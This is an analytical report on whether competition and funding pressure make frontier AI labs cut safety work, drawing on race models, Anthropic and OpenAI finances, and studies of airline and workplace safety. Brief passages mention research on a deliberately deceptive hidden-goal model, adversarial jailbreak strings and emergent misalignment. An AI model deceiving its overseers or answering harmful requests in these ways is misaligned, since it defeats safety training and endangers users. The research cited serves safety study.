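A lab with more money can pay for both faster development and more safety work. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. The extra resources can make AGI less dangerous when few firms compete, but they make it more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold.

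In a crowded race, firms keep developing AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good on average. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined what happens when computing becomes cheaper. They assumed that a lab's performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, depend on its computing as follows:

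p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p is the computing used for performance and X_s the computing used for safety. A and B are constants, α and β measure how much extra computing helps with safety and performance respectively, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If a lab doubles both X_p and X_s, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, the odds fall by 29 percent, even though the lab uses twice as much computing for safety. With θ at 0.5, they rise by 19 percent.

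The lab could put a larger share of its computing into safety instead. But when identical labs compete, cheaper computing still makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. No one knows the value of θ for future AI models, so we can't use the theory to predict whether a richer industry would be safer.

Money improves safety most reliably when it gives one lab a secure lead. If a subsidy made one lab's computing so cheap that its rivals could hardly compete, that lab could win and still afford a very high level of safety. A smaller subsidy might only bring the lab level with the leader, and Jensen and colleagues found that this can lead both to cut corners on safety.

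### How to tell competition from a cash shortage

If competition makes labs rush, Google and Meta should rush much like OpenAI, despite their profits. If the cause is a shortage of cash, the labs with the least money should rush most, and a lab should rush less after raising a large sum.

A lab's place in the race complicates comparisons between rich and poor labs, because wealth doesn't determine who is ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state close behind a bitter rival will cut corners to catch up, but one far behind will not. If the poorest lab were also closest behind the leader, either lack of money or competition could explain its haste.

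*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

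The effects the researchers had predicted did not appear. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose safe development no more often than those facing 60 percent, and their appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment can't show how readily people would endanger outsiders.

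Competition and a shortage of cash can also reinforce each other. Suppose investors will fund only the lab that appears to be ahead, and the trailing lab in the first example has no other source of money. Losing would then bankrupt the trailing lab, so its enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The leader must cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. This happens even if the leader is rich, because the trailing lab's enmity limits how safe the leader can be while staying ahead.

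In late 2026, investors were still putting billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic. But some of that money, including most of what Amazon had promised OpenAI, reportedly depended on progress. Under terms like these, a lab that falls behind may lose funding as well as customers.

### Reliability, reputation and agreements

Many race models give a large prize to whoever finishes first, which may exaggerate the value of speed. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new techniques, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect an early leader. A lab that expects to compete for decades has more reason to protect its reputation. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a race to the bottom arises when moving first is an advantage. In other conditions, firms may wait too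 long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also left out customers who pay for reliability, who can give competing firms a reason to do more safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a lab that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The lab could still invest too little, because it received only part of the value its safety work created for others.

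Labs might also agree to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes this exchange, studies two firms that can each stop development for good. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, and both know that the other is rational, they stop in time to limit the danger. But both may continue until disaster strikes if they would learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

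Information therefore has a different effect here than in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where learning a rival's capability could encourage a team to take risks. Labs that want to slow down need to know whether their rivals are still developing new models, and they could learn this without finding out exactly how capable those models are.

A lab could also slow down first and hope that others follow. UChicago News reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast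 they develop new models. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce the danger, but that each lab would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

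## The argument that revenue is needed to pay for safety research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that people who worry about dangerous AI should build the most capable models themselves. The argument is that researchers need such models to study, and that only a company can raise enough money to train them. If that is right, the money these companies are under pressure to earn also pays for safety research.

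The argument has four premises:

- Important safety research needs frontier models.
- Those models cost more than charities or governments will pay.
- A company can cover the cost by selling access to its models.
- A successful company can also change how its competitors behave and what the law requires.

### How the labs have made the case

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it had about 100 employees, it announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore set up a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control.

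At that stage OpenAI wanted money from investors and had no plans to sell much. It said it would focus on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. By February 2026 it was showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

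Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the research case most fully, but doesn't mention using sales to pay for the research. Dario Amodei spoke more directly about money in a February 2026 podcast interview. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," he said, adding that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold each year. He has also said that if the company stayed on the sidelines, it would "lose and stop existing as a company".

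Anthropic's share prospectus, or S-1, presents the same idea to investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* summarises the prospectus's central claim as the paradox that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer, even though more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously.

### Which research needs a frontier model

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for working on the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it.

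Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because some research requires changing the model or examining its internal workings. Vox described one such project in 2023. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was planning to build a version of Claude with a stated goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models.

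However, much useful safety research has not needed the largest models. Anthropic itself planned to study deception by training it into small models that couldn't do much harm. Its early successes in interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing, also came from small language models.

Researchers outside the labs have made important discoveries with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found strings of text that made these models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked, with varying success, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that after models were trained to write insecure code without telling the user, some gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared in an open-weight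 model and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers retrained through a service OpenAI sells to customers.

Other work requires a lab's cooperation, but the people doing it don't have to earn the money that pays for the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). METR needed access to Anthropic to learn this, since it could not have done so from open-weight models, but it did not need a frontier model of its own.

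The first premise therefore holds for some safety research but not all of it. That research requires somebody to build a frontier model, but not necessarily a safety-minded company. Anthropic answers that research has little effect unless a lab also knows how to build the results into real systems quickly. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, says that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which too little computing power or a failed training run could put at risk.

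### What charities and governments could pay

Anthropic's fundraising shows how quickly the cost outgrew ordinary philanthropy. Its first round, in May 2021, raised $124 million and was led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). A few wealthy donors could have given that much. A single round in May 2026 raised $65 billion, more than 500 times as much.

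Safety budgets outside the labs are tiny compared with a frontier lab's computing bill. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical research in early 2025. Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 averages about $49 million a day. At that rate, the British money would cover two and a half days of computing, and the Open Philanthropy money less than one.

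But that compares a safety budget with the cost of an entire company. Anthropic has said that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If that week was typical, and if all the computing that didn't serve customers counted as research, safety would have used roughly $390 million worth of computing in half a year. That is still more than those outside programmes offered, but a large government could afford it.

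Governments have also paid for more expensive science. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that training a frontier model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. A public laboratory could have trained frontier models at that time if politicians had wanted one, but costs have since risen so much that it would now be a much larger commitment. The second premise is accurate about what governments have chosen to spend, but their past spending is little evidence of how much they could spend.

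### Whether sales can cover the cost

Anthropic's revenue now covers its computing costs. These costs were 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI, whose operating losses exceeded its revenue in the first half of 2026, still relies on investors.

Anthropic relied on investors in its early years too. In April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, it raised $580 million for infrastructure to study more powerful models. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude went on sale only in March 2023. Until then, Anthropic had almost no revenue from customers, yet it did the kind of research that its argument describes.

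Investors may put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company with no product, but they are unlikely to put in tens of billions unless they expect large sales. Revenue therefore pays for some safety research directly and helps a lab raise the rest of the money from investors.

### Influence over other labs and the law

A lab might do good by setting an example, even if its own research achieved little. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's existence "hopefully causes other organizations to become more like us", a remark repeated in Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026). The company calls this a "race to the top", meaning that if one lab shows it can be careful and still succeed, others have a reason to compete on safety.

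Anthropic can cite safety frameworks, the rules that labs publish about which tests and protections a model needs, as evidence of its influence on other labs. The company's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have all adopted approaches similar to Anthropic's. These companies may not have copied Anthropic, since governments and outside researchers were also asking for such rules. The document also warns that companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful.

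A law would be harder to abandon. Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law would cover Anthropic's main rivals, so Anthropic would no longer bear these costs alone. A charity could have written the same proposal, but legislators may listen more closely to a company that would have to obey the law. However, they also have reason to suspect that the company is protecting its own business.

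### Whether earning the money makes AI more dangerous

Critics object that a lab can earn this revenue only by building more capable models, which is what creates the danger. Anthropic reportedly spends 6 percent of its research computing budget on safety, or almost $16 on other research for every dollar on safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

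One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the 2023 document, accepted that the company needed to raise money and that releases and deals with large technology companies might be necessary, but still feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI by racing each other. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is secondhand, but it suggests that some former allies have turned against the company.

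In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" in which safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. The company said that it generally didn't publish work that made models more capable, and that it had begun releasing Claude only once the best public models were closer to it in capability.

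The dispute depends heavily on what other labs would have done. If OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would have advanced just as quickly without Anthropic, its work on capabilities adds little danger. Critics reply that Anthropic's founders helped start the race. Before leaving OpenAI, several of them worked out the "scaling laws" that predict how models improve with size, and their team led the training of GPT-3. That history makes it harder to assume the race would have happened anyway, though it doesn't settle what Anthropic should do today, when four other labs would carry on without it. But Anthropic has now overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so its releases put more pressure on its closest rival than they did in 2023.

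Amodei most recently answered that a lab can give up some of its speed to allow more time for safety. On the day of the listing, he compared Anthropic to a driver who could go 200 miles per hour but chooses 90, and said the company uses the difference to build the model properly. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. According to thezvi, Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus a few weeks earlier, where it described slowing down as a step for the whole industry that it would not take alone.

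### Dependence on customers and investors

A company that relies on sales may also start to avoid safety measures that drive customers away. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). None accounted for more than 10 percent, but losing two or three of them would hurt the company's finances.

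Raising money hasn't removed this pressure. Amodei described the struggle to survive within days of Anthropic announcing a $30 billion round. In the prospectus, the founders quote advice from several partners: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth." A high valuation commits a company to growth that investors have already paid for, so a lab that raises money on optimistic terms may have less freedom afterwards.

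Anthropic's main protection against financial pressure is its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit. The founders keep a majority of the votes on ordinary matters, but a separate trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board.

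Commentators disagree about how much protection this gives. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must simply trust the founders. This is a drawback for investors, but it also prevents them from voting for faster releases. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Under any voting arrangement, customers can still leave and suppliers can still demand payment.

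### Whether safety spending can keep up

A richer lab can spend more on safety each year and still not keep up with the risks of its systems. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, a lab that doubles the computing power it uses for both performance and safety can still make a disaster more likely if systems become much harder to make safe as they improve.

One reply is that safety findings can also protect people from other companies' models, since other labs can use any method that a lab publishes. Another is that capable models may do some of the safety research. Anthropic's 2023 research plans relied on AI systems helping people supervise other AI systems, which would make safety research cheaper as models improved.

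Safety research is also hard to define. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Anthropic maintains that this was safety research even though it made chatbots much more profitable. If so, the 6 percent figure may leave out work that improves both safety and sales. But such work needs the least protection from financial pressure, because customers are willing to pay for it. They have less reason to pay for an experiment that might show the lab should stop selling its model.

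### Shares pledged to charity

A lab's financial success can also fund safety research outside the lab. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Some of this money will probably go to AI safety, since many early employees came from that field, but the donors can choose other causes.

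These gifts consist largely of shares, so they lose value if the share price falls before the charity can sell. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value had already slipped towards $1 trillion nine days after the listing. A charity that hired researchers counting on these pledges might have to dismiss them during a downturn, when the labs were also cutting costs.

The pledges also give employees some voting power inside Anthropic. Employees receive a special class of shares that can vote on limited matters, and thezvi says these votes are almost entirely in proportion to what each employee has pledged. This gives more weight to people who won't keep the money themselves, though they may still want a high share price because it would mean more money for the causes they care about.

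OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Under the 2019 plan, its nonprofit would have received all profits above the cap. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would instead keep control and become a large shareholder, which would give it "better resources". OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took its new form in October 2025. As a shareholder, the nonprofit responsible for restraining the company becomes richer when the company's value rises.

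Independent researchers could face a milder version of this conflict. If much of their funding came from people who own shares in the labs, a rule that slowed the labs down might also reduce the researchers' grants. They could still criticise the labs freely, and donors who care about safety may want them to. But outside funding would depend partly on how well the labs do.

### Making safety spending possible and causing it

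The labs' argument mostly supports the claim that they couldn't afford safety work without revenue. It gives less support to the claim that earning more causes them to do more of it. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, so its founders' aims must explain why it began the work, and investors' money explains how it could afford to.

The prospectus doesn't suggest that the second claim follows automatically. It describes safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and says the company must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. An extra billion dollars of revenue could go to any of them. OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but that alone doesn't show which company spent more on safety. Better evidence would come from what companies do when they gain or lose money for reasons unrelated to safety.

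## What studies of other industries found about money and safety

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that the ideal test of whether money affects safety would give extra cash to one of two identical companies at random and compare their injuries afterwards. No one can run that test on frontier labs, and five labs with few recorded accidents are too small a sample for ordinary statistics. Economists have come closer in industries with many companies and official accident records. Most found that safety got worse when money was short, usually by a modest amount.

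### Airline profits and accidents

Economists could compare US airlines' safety with their finances because crashes are hard to hide and airlines had to report their accounts to the government. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, collected data on the accidents, flights and profits of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. She also adjusted for flight length, foreign and Alaskan routes, an airline's experience, and anything that made a particular year safer for the whole industry.

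When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in these data, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with the average record of the early to mid-1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise. If profits had no effect, chance would produce a result this far from zero about 7 percent of the time. The true effect could also be twice as large.

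Bad management might make an airline lose money and have more accidents, without the losses causing the accidents. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes any lasting differences in the quality of management. The link between profits and safety became stronger, so permanently bad management is unlikely to explain it, although a new chief executive could still have damaged both profits and maintenance.

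The effect seemed to come mostly from smaller airlines. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the six largest, but there were too few accidents to be sure that large and small airlines differed. She therefore turned to "incidents", hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage and happen far more often. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with slightly more reports. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, since a careful airline may report more of its near misses.

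Rose suggested that federal inspectors may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would leave those airlines less freedom to cut safety when profits fall. Large airlines may also find it easier to raise money. Her data couldn't show which explanation was right.

Earlier researchers, including Devra Golbe in 1986, had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose attributed this to small samples. When she split her own data into ten-year periods, higher profits still went with fewer accidents, but the margin of error doubled. The earlier studies may also have found little because they covered the long-established major airlines. When Rose broke down her results by airline size, she found no clear effect at the biggest carriers either. William Evans, who studied 105 airlines between 1970 and 1987, reached almost the same overall estimate as Rose, though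 with less precision.

### Airline service in distress and in bankruptcy

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, compared airlines in financial distress with airlines in bankruptcy. They measured quality by late flights and mishandled bags, which are much more common than accidents, and adjusted for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial trouble. Airlines in distress did worse on both measures, while bankruptcy affected quality differently.

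An American airline can keep flying while bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a court holds off creditors while the company reorganises. The airline can stop paying many of its old debts and return leased aircraft it no longer wants. Ciliberto and Schenone (2012), in *Are the bankrupt skies the friendliest?*, found that airlines used Chapter 11 to make their fleets permanently younger.

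A company may therefore treat its customers worst while it is still struggling to pay its creditors. Once a court suspends those payments, it has more cash to spend on keeping customers. But late bags are a poor proxy for safety failures. Passengers notice a late bag the same day and can choose another airline, but they cannot tell whether a mechanic skipped an inspection.

### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

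Cohn and Wardlaw studied a much larger group of companies. They matched injury logs kept by 25,380 American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The government had surveyed about 7,900 of these workplaces more than once, so the researchers could see how injuries at the same site changed as its owner's debts rose or fell.

When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 percent of its assets, a typical difference between companies, injuries were 5.6 percent higher the following year, or about one extra injury a year for every 430 workers. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Debt in earlier years predicted injuries but debt in later years didn't, which suggests that the debt came first.

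A company's cash balance predicted injuries less reliably than its debt did. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time. Those companies may have had fewer injuries for other reasons, such as better managers. The researchers also warned against treating the link with debt as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

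Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that gave companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 and 2008, lenders stopped renewing many loans, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, giving oil companies more money to spend on their other businesses. For each event, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

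| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries for a typical change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Not significant in one version that compared workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of companies with large debts due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | The two groups differed, and their injury rates followed different trends before the crisis |
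| Changes in the oil price | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

These percentages are larger than the changes Cohn and Wardlaw observed, because the tax holiday and the credit crisis each changed cash flow by only about 30 percent of the typical amount the table assumes. After the tax holiday, injuries at the affected workplaces fell by about 2 percent compared with unaffected workplaces.

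Each result could have another explanation, but a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three, because the events affected largely different companies and injuries moved in the expected direction each time. In the tax and oil cases, the extra cash also reduced injuries more at companies with more debt, as we would expect if those companies had been putting off safety work for lack of money.

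Filer and Golbe reported the opposite in 2003, finding that companies with more debt broke fewer federal safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the sample was small and that the study didn't compare each company with itself over time. A company can also save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule, for instance by training them less.

Lenders may make safety worse when they gain power over a company. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. If a company breaks one, its lenders can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety deteriorated after such breaches and attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Lenders have good reason to prevent a gamble that could bankrupt the company. But they may be willing to cut a training budget if they expect it to cause only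 a few more injuries and the loan to be repaid on time.

### Debt and product recalls

An AI lab's users are more like customers who buy a faulty product than like injured workers, who are employed by the company and can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious.

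The study used the credit crisis and two other events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. Companies with more debt due when the crisis began had more recalls afterwards, and Cohn and Wardlaw found a similar rise in injuries from the same crisis. Both results depend on the assumption that companies hadn't arranged their debts with a crisis in mind.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because a recall happens only after someone discovers the fault and the company or a regulator acts on it. A company short of cash might put off an expensive recall, which would make the study understate the effect of debt. A regulator might also inspect financially troubled companies more closely, and the effect would then look too large.

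### Companies that just meet their targets

Managers can feel pressure to save money even when their company has plenty. Financial analysts forecast a listed company's quarterly profit, and its share price often falls if it misses the forecast. If analysts expect $100 million and the company is heading for $99 million, its managers could close the gap by postponing $1 million of maintenance. The same saving would make little difference if the company were heading for $80 million, and it wouldn't be needed at $120 million.

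In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel used workplace injury records from the federal safety agency to test whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects worker safety. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts had higher rates of injury and illness than those that missed badly or beat them comfortably, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. The comparison can't show directly that managers cut back on safety to meet forecasts, because they might instead have demanded more overtime, which also leads to injuries. Either way, shareholders looking only at profits would have seen nothing wrong, since the companies with more injuries had met their forecasts.

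A later study by Madsen found a similar pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Madsen doubted that managers deliberately sacrificed safety to reach a target.

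This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Rose. She looked for a steady relationship, in which every fall in profit makes an airline more dangerous, while Madsen found that airlines doing very badly were safer than those close to their goals. The studies covered different periods and measured financial performance differently, so they could both be right. But if Madsen's pattern holds generally, safety may depend less on how much money a company has than on how close it is to a financial target its managers badly want to reach.

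Cohn and Wardlaw, with Nestoriak, also found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies. They argued that leaving the stock market had relieved the pressure for quick results. Private equity buyers usually add a lot of debt to a company, which the earlier evidence suggests should have raised injury rates. But the new owners may also have managed the companies better, which could have reduced injuries even if the pressure had not changed.

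Budget targets inside a company can have the same effect, even when the company is profitable. In 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which it traced to pressure to cut costs.

Since its listing, Anthropic has faced analysts' forecasts every quarter, and a funding round can create a similar target for OpenAI.

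### Whether companies gamble near failure

A company can neglect maintenance simply because it has no money to pay for it, so none of these results shows that owners gamble when their company is close to failure. Economists have tested for gambling by looking at the investments companies choose as their finances get worse, and two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

In a 2008 study of a large sample of US companies, Assaf Eisdorfer looked at how they invested when the economy became more uncertain. Healthy companies usually delay investment at such times, because waiting for better information can save them from a costly mistake. Eisdorfer found that distressed companies didn't hold back in the same way, which is what the theory of risk-shifting predicts.

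Erik Gilje's 2016 study of oil and gas companies' projects found that as companies came closer to financial distress, they shifted money away from exploratory wells in unproven ground and towards wells in known fields, which are less risky.

Franchise value may explain part of the difference, because a company approaching distress may still have oil fields worth protecting, while one already deep in distress may not. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Dionne and colleagues found a similar threshold among airlines in 1997. Debt seemed to affect the likelihood of accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

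Lenders can also monitor an oil company more easily than most borrowers. They can check how much oil it has in the ground, count its wells and refuse to renew its loans. Eisdorfer's sample included many businesses whose risks were harder for lenders to see. The risks of a release decision at an AI lab are probably also hard for lenders to see.

Exploratory wells also take longer to earn money. An oil company that needs cash this year may drill in a known field for that reason alone, even if its owners want to take more risk. A lab short of cash might likewise abandon an uncertain research project that would take years and release its current model sooner. It would appear to be taking less financial risk while exposing its users to more danger. Gilje's result therefore gives little reassurance about safety, because a less risky investment isn't always less likely to hurt people.

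### What carries over to frontier labs

AI labs face much the same temptation to skimp on safety as companies in other industries. Maintenance and training cost money now, but their benefit is preventing later accidents, and no one can count accidents that don't happen. Cohn and Wardlaw interviewed safety staff, who repeatedly named tight budgets as an important obstacle. Testing an AI model also costs money now and delays sales. Its benefits are probably even harder to measure, because engineers have many years of records on worn valves and almost none on advanced AI.

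The industrial companies also had their own reasons to prevent injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury cost a company about $99,000 in higher wages, lost work and other expenses, though they warned that the estimate involved many assumptions. Injuries still rose when companies were short of money. An AI lab may bear a smaller share of the harm it causes, so it could have less reason to protect its safety budget.

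Regulation probably makes the difference larger. Federal inspectors hold airlines to a minimum standard, which limits how much even a desperate carrier can save. A frontier lab resembles the largest airlines in its access to money, but it has no comparable inspectors. Most of its model testing goes beyond what the law requires, so it could cut much further without breaking a rule.

The labs' access to money is the best reason to expect financial pressure to affect safety less there than in the industries studied. OpenAI and Anthropic sold billions of dollars of new shares in 2026, which most of the companies in these studies couldn't do when their cash ran low. The evidence on debt also applies only loosely to labs financed mainly by shares, at least while they can use the computing capacity they pay for. For now, the findings on forecasts and profit goals fit the labs better, because they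 concern companies that may have plenty of money. But those findings are weaker evidence, because they rely on differences between companies rather than the effects of a sudden windfall or crisis.

The size of the effect that money has on safety is the hardest finding to apply to AI labs. Most of the injuries that Cohn and Wardlaw counted didn't keep the worker home for even a day, so a 6 percent rise in them can't be used to estimate how much a shortage of cash would change the chance of an AI disaster. Even among airlines, fatal accidents were so rare that Rose could only roughly estimate how profits affected them.

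Injuries fell when companies received a tax break or when oil prices rose, which gives some support to the labs' argument that revenue pays for safety. But the extra money didn't make the work at those sites more dangerous. A factory whose owner gets a tax break can buy better guards for the same machines. A lab usually earns more by selling more capable models, which may also need more safety work. The closest equivalent would be a lab that received new money and kept the same models and release dates.

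Researchers won't be able to repeat Rose's study on AI labs for a long time. Her airlines had nearly 1,000 accidents, and she could still only just detect the effect of profits. Five labs observed for ten years would provide 50 annual records, compared with her 726, and perhaps a handful of serious accidents. Economists counted accidents because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. Safety spending would be a more useful measure at frontier labs, because they have too few accidents for statistical analysis.

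## What labs disclose about their safety spending

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, a rare disclosure by a frontier lab. It published the estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also reports measures of how much of Anthropic's research Claude does and how well the company oversees its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help.

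### What the 6 percent counts

The 6 percent is a share of research computing, so it excludes the computing used to answer customers' questions. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of safety work.

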